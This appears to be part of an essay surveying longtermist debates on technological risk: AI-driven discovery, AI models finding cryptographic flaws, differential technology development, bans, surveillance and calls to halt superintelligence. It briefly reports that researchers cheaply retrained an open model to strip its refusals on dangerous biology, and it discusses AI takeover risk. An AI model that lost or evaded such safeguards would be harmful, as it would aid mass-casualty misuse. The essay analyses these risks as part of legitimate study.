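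In one of their examples, if fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, the waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even with no carbon emissions. This is a remote possibility, but it is the kind of danger that worried Hans Jonas, in which a technology does harm by working as intended.

They also explain why people cannot leave all this to a friendly superintelligence. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country before anything smarter exists, and would then control the more capable AI that followed. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of getting all of them, but the winner would have no reason to agree to this afterwards. Some institutions also move slowly whatever advice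 they receive. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead.

The definition of a grand challenge partly answers critics of existential-risk research. A development qualifies if how people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference between immediate, painless extinction and the best that a perfectly moral and cooperative civilisation could achieve. A tyranny that permanently seized 1 per cent of all resources could qualify, though this is far below the 50 or 90 per cent losses that Greaves considers as thresholds for an existential catastrophe. The definition also covers a world regime that might one day fall but probably won't.

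MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people can use the concept without assuming that the distant future matters. Someone who cares only about the next few decades can apply it to those decades. This lets more people use the definition, but whether a survivable disaster meets the threshold then depends on the period each person chooses. Suppose the best possible future lasts a million years and every year is equally valuable. A disaster that halved the value of one century would remove 0.005 per cent of the total, a twentieth of the threshold. If only the next fifty years count, a disaster that halved the value of ten of them would remove 10 per cent, a hundred times the threshold. A longtermist who adopts the new term can therefore still give very little weight to a disaster from which humanity recovers.

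MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the analysis should include the speed of progress, but they don't accept the critics' view of how speed affects total risk. They say that fast progress brings its own difficulties because human decisions cannot speed up with it, and they expect the annual risk of a global catastrophe to be significantly higher for many years. But they don't say that fast progress would be worse than slow progress. Total risk could still be lower if the dangerous years are few enough, and they also expect richer societies to spend more on safety.

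### Dangerous knowledge from obedient machines

In the talk *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies in the power it provides, whoever ends up using it. ASI here means systems that outperform people at almost any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Most of the debate is about whether people would lose control of such systems, which Nielsen thinks is the wrong thing to concentrate on.

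Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks an ASI for help in causing a pandemic. One real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists, and its leaders went from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about. The historian Charles Townshend writes that police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Aum was more competent than many other groups that have wanted an apocalypse, and Nielsen fears that ASI would make such competence much more common.

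A well-designed ASI would refuse the request. Nielsen doubts that refusals can hold for long, because everyone who builds such a system has to agree on what it should refuse. Armed forces and people who believe knowledge should be free will want systems without such limits. Others can remove the limits afterwards. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars to make it much more helpful with dangerous biology.

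Nielsen also thinks there is a more basic problem than bad actors. Useful and dangerous truths are closely related, so a machine that is good at finding one kind will find the other. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons. This is von Neumann's argument from 1955, applied to a machine that could make discoveries in months that might have taken people centuries. Nielsen calls a cheap, simple technology that could kill nearly everyone a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one, but if one is possible, faster research brings its discovery closer, whether or not the AI doing the research is obedient.

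Nielsen concludes that much work on AI alignment will ultimately do harm. The market pays for alignment because companies need their products to behave as intended, and such products make ASI easier to sell and quicker to arrive. But the market does not pay anyone to stop dangerous techniques from spreading. This argument is a version of the charge of self-defeat, and whether it holds depends on how much alignment work lowers some risks and raises others, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that ASI carries a 10 per cent risk of takeover and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophic misuse. If alignment work halves the first risk but doubles the second by putting ASI into many more hands, the sum rises from 20 to 25 per cent. If it raises the second by only a quarter, the sum falls to 17.5 per cent.

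A commenter on a forum copy of *ASI existential risk* defended alignment on other grounds. The commenter wrote that better vaccines, laboratory controls and similar measures only buy time, whereas an aligned ASI could be more reliable than any human institution and so provide lasting safety. For that to work, the aligned ASI would have to come first and then stop everyone else from building or misusing a rival. It would need powers much like the worldwide surveillance Bostrom proposed, and whoever controlled it might likewise never give up that control.

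Nielsen takes more seriously the reply that society will cope as it usually does. People have mostly let inventions happen and dealt with problems as they appeared. Some innovations, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, did lasting harm, but thousands of others caused no lasting trouble for each one that did. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term, and predicts that people who worry about catastrophe will mostly look wrong for a while. It could fail if a danger arrived too suddenly for anyone to respond, and experts do misjudge such dangers. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

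### Why adoption may be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting enough time. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and expect people to control it much as they control other technologies. They consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent.

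Their argument depends on separating several steps that forecasters tend to treat as one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* starts with the invention of a method, such as a new way to train models. Companies then build products that use it, and individuals and firms decide whether to buy them. Finally, organisations change their procedures, and governments their laws, to suit the new tools. Each step depends on the ones before it, and experience from the later steps guides the next round of invention. A laboratory breakthrough therefore changes little until many people have done the slow work of putting it to use. On his blog, the former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the essay's claim that diffusion can go no faster than "human, organizational, and institutional change".

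Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes software that predicts which defendants will reoffend or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these programs still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. People are reluctant to trust such decisions to a system they cannot understand, so safety concerns are one reason adoption is slow. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critical reply from AI Futures Project, includes their passage on this software. The evidence is good for courts and social services but weaker for software companies, which can try a new tool the day it comes out and abandon it soon after.

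Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that the conclusion does not follow. AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but so are the effects of steam engines and epidemics, which are different kinds of things.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan themselves state a limit to their argument about slow adoption that matters more for the hazards of invention. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of jobs and growth but not their view of danger. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, where the essay also appeared, they explain that slow adoption was only ever their argument about the economy. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers does not have to retrain its staff or satisfy its regulator. Whether misuse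 does great harm depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient society is.

Slow adoption may even make misuse worse, because attackers can use an invention at once while defenders wait for funding, contractors and scheduled downtime. A hospital that takes five years to install a new record system will probably be slow to install a new security system too. Its caution protects patients from hastily adopted medical algorithms but leaves them exposed to anyone who finds a flaw in the old software.

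### What the laboratories have reported

If AI were about to produce a century of technological progress in a decade, the companies that build it should be among the first to notice. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One new model beat this trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation.

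A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave AI more credit. He considered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

The two statements can both be true. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, ideas keep getting harder to find, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. If AI now supplies much of the extra effort, it is a major factor in the gains even though the line on the graph has not become steeper. Also, speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by a smaller factor. If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time on a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 64 per cent as long as before, so it runs about 1.6 times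 as fast.

The October report gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows a company adopting AI very quickly without a matching jump in results. It is only weak evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect the explosion only after AI can do nearly all the intellectual work of research. The company has not reached that point, since people are still involved in 88 per cent of its code changes. How the index changes as that percentage falls towards zero would distinguish between the two views.

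Google also said in May 2026 that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for $917 in fees. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, objected that Google had not released the code, the instructions or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. They also noted that the instructions ran to thousands of lines and that undergraduates often build simple operating systems as coursework. They still saw the project as one more sign that such agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help. Even if Google's account is accurate, it is evidence about the cost of a familiar kind of work and has little bearing on whether AI can make discoveries.

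### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private and proves who sent them, gives better evidence about both discovery and danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected AI to accelerate this sort of field first, since researchers can make progress by reasoning and calculation without waiting for laboratory experiments.

In July 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, described the first of two cases in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. One of its models, working with a single researcher, had found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of the cryptography now in use. Experts had examined it for two years. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find an attack that effectively halved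 the strength of its keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the work from about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to about 2<sup>64</sup>, a reduction by a factor of 18 billion billion.

HAWK was not yet in use, so no one was harmed. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). Cryptographers publish their designs and invite attacks in order to find flaws before the designs are used, as happened here.

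The second case concerned cryptography already in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its rival OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no sudden collapse was coming, but noted that the companies still wanted everyone to switch to the new standards faster.

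They had told the US government first. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these findings had prompted a warning the National Security Agency issued three days earlier. On the day of the warning, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also signed by Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, backed the government's call to adopt the new standards as soon as possible.

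Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they did not name the affected algorithms in their statement. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies had restricted access to the research and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They plan to finish the most critical systems sooner.

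### Whether the defence kept pace

The defenders made the discovery first, and a replacement was ready because NIST had been preparing for a different danger, quantum computers. It began looking for new algorithms in 2016 and published the first finished standards in 2024. If AI models had found the same weaknesses in 2018, there would have been nothing to switch to, and developing a replacement would have taken years. That preparation for one hazard happened to cover another is an argument for broad defences of the kind that Avin and colleagues recommend, though nobody should count on such luck each time.

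Installing the defence is the slow part. The danger now depends on whether somebody hostile finds the weaknesses before organisations have switched. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of this is 3 per cent a month. For a company that finishes in seven months, the total chance is

1 − 0.97<sup>7</sup> = 19 per cent.

For one that takes four years, it is 1 − 0.97<sup>48</sup>, or 77 per cent. AI companies have money, expert staff and fairly new systems. A small water company or a rural hospital may have none of these, and so may stay vulnerable for longer.

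The companies gain time by keeping their methods secret, but everyone else has to decide how urgently to act without knowing which of their systems are weak. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and they point out that laboratories outside the United States do this research too. Yet by withholding their methods, they assume that adversaries have not already made these discoveries. Both positions make sense if rivals are some months behind.

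The case also shows how AI could concentrate power. For a time, two companies and one government knew of flaws in mathematics that other countries depended on. The National Security Agency protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it has reasons both to fix such flaws and to exploit them. Nothing suggests that it exploited these. But if AI makes such discoveries common, whoever has the best models will repeatedly learn of other people's weaknesses before those people do.

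### What an extinction-only analysis would record

Neither case would belong on a list of threats to human survival. Even if criminals had found the December weaknesses first, the likely results would have been theft, forged messages, exposed secrets and perhaps some deaths where hospitals lost their systems. This falls well short even of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. An analyst using Ord's broader approach might treat broken cryptography as a risk factor, since armies and power grids depend on secure communication, but would probably estimate that it adds very little risk.

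That small number may be right for existential risk alone. Leaving the case out of the analysis would still be a mistake, because it provides real measurements where most of the models use guesses. Finding something that experts had missed in two years of review took 60 hours. The standards that now offer protection took eight years to produce, and a well-funded company needs about seven months to install them once it decides to hurry. These intervals determine whether speed adds to risk, and nobody has comparable figures for a danger that could kill everyone.

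The case lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor because most of the protection came from institutions that predate modern AI, such as public testing, a standards agency and the habit of warning defenders first. Rival companies also cooperated with one another and with their government, so the prediction that competition would prevent this was wrong here. However, reporting the flaws required little sacrifice from the companies and protected their own systems too.

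The cryptography example is less reassuring about biology, the field that worries Nielsen most. Cryptographers could prepare a substitute in advance because they could choose different mathematics, but people can't replace their immune systems. If an AI found a comparable weakness in the human immune system, researchers might design a vaccine quickly, but people would remain vulnerable while researchers tested it, manufacturers made billions of doses and health officials persuaded people to take them.

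## Stopping, slowing or steering technology

If a vaccine would take years to reach everybody, the safest protection against an engineered virus may be for nobody to learn how to make the virus. Cremer and Kemp complain that existential-risk researchers, who blame new technology for most of the risk this century, seldom ask how to stop the dangerous parts of it. Their main example is Ord's *The Precipice*. They say Ord accepts that slowing or halting AI could help avoid the greatest risk on his list, but he recommends research on making advanced AI safe and does not call for moratoria, transparency rules or surveys of what citizens want.

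Some longtermists believe that people will eventually invent whatever is possible. Some think that rivalry makes restraint hopeless, and some think that longtermists are too few to stop anything and should try to steer technology instead. The same people often hold all three beliefs, but the beliefs support different policies.

### Whether every possible technology will arrive

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He doesn't assume that anyone will aim for each capability, because progress in other fields keeps making a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. He accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some technologies may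 be too difficult however long people try, and others may never attract anyone to build them.

Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, illustrates the conjecture in *Differential Technology Development* with the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers finished building most of it in 1991, but Sandberg notes that the craftsmen of Babbage's time could probably have built it. The machine came more than a century and a half late for lack of effort rather than knowledge.

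The conjecture is a reason to doubt that any ban can last for ever, but not to doubt that one can last for generations. A delay that long would be a great success if the invention were a new plague. Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Sandberg treats the conjecture as a reason for countries to work together to stop it from coming true, since some of the technologies it predicts could end the world.

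### Rivalry and a small movement

Cremer and Kemp describe a more sophisticated argument, in which military and economic competition determines what people build. Countries and companies that adopt a powerful technology beat those that refuse it, so somebody will almost certainly build anything that gives a large strategic advantage. The argument applies to the near future as well as the distant one. It also suggests that if rivalry is the cause, a treaty binding all the rivals could remove it.

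Cremer and Kemp doubt that competition controls technology so tightly. They say that scholars who study technology and society largely dismiss determinism, and that people used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. Water mills were more efficient and dependable than coal-fired steam engines, but early factory owners switched to steam because the engines could be placed in towns, where many desperate people needed work. This shows that the more efficient and dependable machine isn't always adopted, but it hardly weakens the argument about competition, since the owners wanted an advantage in hiring.

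In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit argues that longtermists don't have the power to halt technological progress, though many of them would probably slow it if they could. Balwit considers a general pause deeply implausible without a disaster, and thinks longtermists would lose their chance to make technology safer if they campaigned for one.

Lacking the power to stop a technology is a weak reason for not calling for it to be stopped. Campaigners could not ban landmines on their own, but they got a treaty in 1997. The fear of losing influence is a better reason, but its strength depends on how much that influence achieves, which Balwit does not measure. Balwit is also mainly responding to a demand to pause all technology, whereas Cremer and Kemp ask about stopping its dangerous parts. Longtermists already supported stopping some experiments in biology.

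### Changing the order of inventions

In ancient China, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. Sandberg thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up one technology to limit the harm from another. Nielsen (2024) traces the strategy's modern name, differential technological development, to Bostrom's 2002 paper. The strategy is to delay dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up the ones that protect against them.

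The strategy makes sense even if every technology will arrive in the end, because people may still be able to change the order. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom says researchers should avoid bioweapons and any form of geoengineering that would let one person alter the climate. He adds that they should think carefully before improving DNA synthesis machines, and should work harder on detecting outbreaks and hidden weapons programmes.

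*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which Sandberg co-wrote, turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. It distinguishes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology modifies the dangerous one, as code locks do for nuclear weapons. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one unchanged but limits the damage, as a vaccine does against a virus. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can in place of coal.

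Solar power also shows how early support can make a technology cheaper. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels falls by about 20 per cent each time the total number sold doubles, so ten doublings cut it by 89 per cent. The code locks are a less encouraging example, because American forces resented them, and Sandberg cites a claim that officers deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

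Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed steering technology towards defence in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the d can also stand for decentralised or differential. He wants inventors to work on resisting disease, securing computers, protecting physical infrastructure and helping people judge what is true. He prefers tools that work without a central authority, because people who can easily defend themselves need a powerful state's protection less.

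### A choice between two technologies

Suppose a research ministry can pay for a cheap machine that prints long strands of DNA or for a screening system that blocks dangerous sequences. The machine would help medical researchers, but also anyone who wanted to make a deadly virus. Without the ministry's money, the machine will arrive in six years and the screening in ten. In each year between the two, there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack, and the screening then ends the danger. The total chance of an attack is

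1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> = 7.8 per cent.

The ministry's money would bring either project forward by three years.

| Decision (invented figures) | Machine arrives | Screening arrives | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for neither | Year 6 | Year 10 | 7.8% |
| Pay for the machine | Year 3 | Year 10 | 13.2% |
| Pay for the screening | Year 6 | Year 7 | 2.0% |
| Find the money for both | Year 3 | Year 7 | 7.8% |
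| Pay for neither, and delay the machine by three years | Year 9 | Year 10 | 2.0% |

Speeding up both projects equally does not change the risk. Delaying the machine reduces the risk as much as speeding up the screening does, but it makes medical researchers wait longer for the machine.

The benefit shrinks if the defence is weak. If the screening stopped only half of all attacks, the danger would continue at 1 per cent a year. Paying for the screening would then lower the total risk over the machine's first thirty years only from 29.0 to 26.8 per cent. Bostrom says that changing the order of inventions gains time, but accepts that it is not a solution by itself where protection stays much harder than attack.

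Technologies may also depend on one another. If engineers need a finished machine before they can develop the screening, delaying the machine delays the screening too, and the four dangerous years start later but last just as long.

### Whether anyone can steer this precisely

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone could fill in such a table for real technologies. They ask how scholars could reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which of several technologies that do not yet exist will be most dangerous. Sandberg gives examples of people who misjudged the military consequences of a technology. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth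 bomber.

Sandberg thinks some predictions are easier than these. Physicists knew long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. The danger of an experiment that makes a pathogen spread more easily is equally plain. It also helps if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. He expects the strategy to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose indirect effects are hard to foresee. This is awkward because he also calls the case for applying it to AI "very clear". AI has as many uses as any technology, and Nielsen's worry that safety research will help companies sell more powerful systems concerns an indirect effect of this kind.

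A government needs foresight even to ban a technology, because it has to identify the technology and decide that it is too dangerous. Steering takes more foresight, because the government has to compare several technologies and guess how each will affect the others.

Cremer and Kemp also ask why speeding up some technologies and slowing down others worldwide should be any easier than an outright ban. They are right about slowing technologies down, because a rule that holds back DNA machines for three years is a moratorium, and governments would have to enforce it like any other.

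Speeding up a defence is different because it doesn't need everyone's agreement. Sandberg explains this with the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when a single actor can do something that affects the whole world. Suppose twenty laboratories could each release a risky organism, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64 per cent.

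The same arithmetic favours protective technologies, because one willing funder is enough. If twenty funders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of deciding to fund a new vaccine, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Steering is therefore easier than a ban mainly when it means building defences, and this doesn't help if a good defence is impossible or would come too late.

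### Where restraint has worked

The claim that nobody can stop a strategically useful technology can be tested against historical cases. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in private, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many authorities. The table applies the first two conditions to some of his cases.

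| Technology | Hard to hide? | Strong demand? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather as a weapon | Partly | Weak | No country has a useful version |
| Lasers meant to blind | No | Weak | Countries largely kept to a ban agreed before use |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Strong | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | No | Moderate | A taboo limits their spread, but nobody enforces the treaty |
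| Human cloning | No | Weak | Most countries banned it |
| Strong encryption | No | Strong | It spread despite US export controls |

Cremer and Kemp rely on the treaty against hostile environmental modification, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1976. During the Vietnam War, the United States had seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply routes. Cremer and Kemp think the treaty curtailed further research. Sandberg points out that the technique was limited and unreliable, so countries gave up very little. Rivals can therefore renounce a weapon early, while it barely works, but the case doesn't show that they would renounce one that wins wars.

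The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is somewhat better evidence, because production seemed imminent. The Red Cross said it was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that countries had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. But armies had many other ways to disable an enemy, and some have since developed lasers that dazzle people without permanently blinding them.

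Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they give their owners an enormous advantage. Many countries that could build them have not, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. This counts against the idea that every country must adopt whatever makes it stronger. But control depends on scarce materials, large factories and constant political pressure, and it began only after the weapon existed. The case shows that countries can limit the spread of a decisive weapon, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have agreed not to invent it.

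The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Encryption was even harder to control than biological weapons, because anybody could copy the code and send it abroad.

Bans also affect scientists and companies more than criminals, because scientists usually work in the open and need grants, and companies avoid legal trouble. Banning recreational drugs drastically reduced research on them, while illegal producers kept inventing new ones. Bans are therefore more promising against dangerous discoveries that only well-funded laboratories can make. When the danger comes from people who already break the law, a ban may mostly stop the researchers working on a defence.

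### Surveillance as a remedy

None of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective. That would matter if a single violation could kill billions of people, a possibility that leads Bostrom to consider surveillance. If anyone could cause mass destruction with everyday materials, as in his example of an easily made nuclear bomb, governments could not remove the materials or keep the method secret, and no punishment would deter someone who wanted to destroy civilisation. Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of such people would lower the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because the few who remained might still be enough to destroy it.

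Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI would examine the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. The officer could question the wearer, or send police or a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

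Surveillance of citizens does not stop governments from attacking one another, and Bostrom thinks it might make wars worse by strengthening states. He considers two possible remedies: a global authority able to prevent war and control dangerous technology, or one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. He warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently. Surveillance could also help a despot survive a rebellion.

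These dangers are harder to avoid if, as Bostrom argues, a catastrophe might come with only hours or days of warning, while a reliable system would take years to build. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance without using it fully, but a would-be dictator would then only have to switch it on.

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends any of this. Cremer and Kemp say he argues that extreme surveillance is needed. But a commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay, says his claim is narrow and conditional, because it concerns a world in which one malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, though he says his analysis should make people more favourable to these powers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes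 a passage that calls the argument a "pro tanto" reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh.

So Bostrom does more than explore the idea, but he doesn't recommend it. He argues for one side of the decision and openly leaves out most of the other. The omitted side matters a great deal by the standards of existential-risk research. Suppose, with invented figures, that surveillance would lower the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points but raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by 5. The surveillance would seem worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad, but humanity could recover from devastation that only just met Bostrom's threshold, while a permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed his maxipok rule would therefore have to reject the surveillance if the devastation would be no worse than that threshold.

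Governments also have less drastic choices. For biology, Bostrom suggests background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that ordinary laboratories would not need their own DNA-making machines. These measures would not cover every possible weapon, but governments could adopt them without watching the whole population.

### Calls to stop AI

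In 2021, Cremer and Kemp had good grounds for saying that the field rarely asked how to stop AI. But in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) records that "there was no pause".

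The letter's failure is evidence that companies in a race will not stop just because they are asked. It is weaker evidence about what governments could do, since none imposed a moratorium. But even a milder measure failed in September 2024, when California's governor vetoed a bill meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act. They appeal to the right to life and to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. Even if they are right, states might be obliged only to regulate AI, not to ban it.

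Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence. They want powerful computer chips to be monitored internationally, and suggest limiting anyone outside the system to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country ignored every warning about an unmonitored data centre it had built, they would have other countries destroy the centre, by force if necessary.

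By Sandberg's criteria, AI is a mixed case. The largest systems need huge, visible data centres, which makes them easier to restrict, but demand is enormous and several countries are competing. The equipment may also become easier to hide. If the computing power needed for a given result kept falling by two-thirds a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about five after nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also outlaw publishing research on more efficient methods. Their ban would have to control ideas as well as machines, which could be difficult, judging by the history of encryption.

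Their plan also carries risks. A state might mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a war, or use inspections to spy on its rivals. These dangers are smaller than those of watching every person on Earth, but anyone who recommends the plan still has to weigh them against the danger from AI.

Buterin has moved some way from steering towards stopping. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered requiring large AI computers to get weekly permission from several international bodies. By withholding it, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He would turn to this only if making people legally liable for harm their AI causes proved too weak.

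In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and there is strong public support for it. The second condition partly provides what Cremer and Kemp wanted, because it gives ordinary people a say in whether the risk is worth taking. But the statement is very short and does not explain how to enforce the prohibition or measure public support.

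The disagreement continued in 2026, when Bostrom favoured rapid development and a short pause in many scenarios, Häggström rejected any acceleration, and Growiec and Prettner found that humanity might do better without such AI. The old charge no longer fits the field's treatment of AI, because some of its best-known members demand a halt and others have worked out how a halt could work, though many still prefer to steer AI's development.

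### Halting one technology or slowing them all

Almost all of these proposals are about a single technology. The 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence but not other AI. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology. Neither proposal would stop people from developing vaccines, batteries or better crops.

Bostrom draws the same distinction. Stopping technological development altogether would require people everywhere to give up almost all inventive activity, and he calls only this "hardly realistic". He thinks it would also be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he supports giving up some particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A cheaper way to make bomb material could help more countries get nuclear weapons, and he doubts that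 slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for it.

A general slowdown would be harder to enforce than a ban on one technology and would not necessarily change the order in which dangers and defences arrive. In the DNA machine example, delaying both projects by three years would still leave four dangerous years. A slowdown could still help if it gave governments more time to prepare, since laws and treaties are among the slowest defences. Read's wish to reduce humanity's overall technological power depends on this kind of benefit, and fulfilling it would also mean giving up or delaying many harmless inventions.

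With AI, it is harder to separate a ban on one technology from a general slowdown. If advanced AI would compress a century of invention into a decade, halting it would also hold back much of biology, weapons research and medicine. People who fear such rapid change may welcome this even if they think AI itself would stay obedient. People waiting for new treatments have reason to object, and so do those who hope AI will protect humanity from other dangers. McAleese found that the best date for superintelligence depends on how large those other dangers are, and recommends work that should help whether they are large or small, such as AI safety research and faster development of protective technologies.

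## What counting these hazards does to longtermist priorities

Even a perfect ban or defence deals with only some dangers. If people keep inventing things, other dangers will follow, and whoever survives this century may face much the same odds in the next. Counting the process behind these hazards can therefore make work on existential risk less urgent for longtermists, although the critics who call for counting it usually expect the opposite. The case for giving the future priority depends on the future being long, and a civilisation that never becomes safe probably won't last long.

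### If the danger never ends

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, develops this argument without rejecting any longtermist values. He starts from a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value comes afterwards. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

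v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r.

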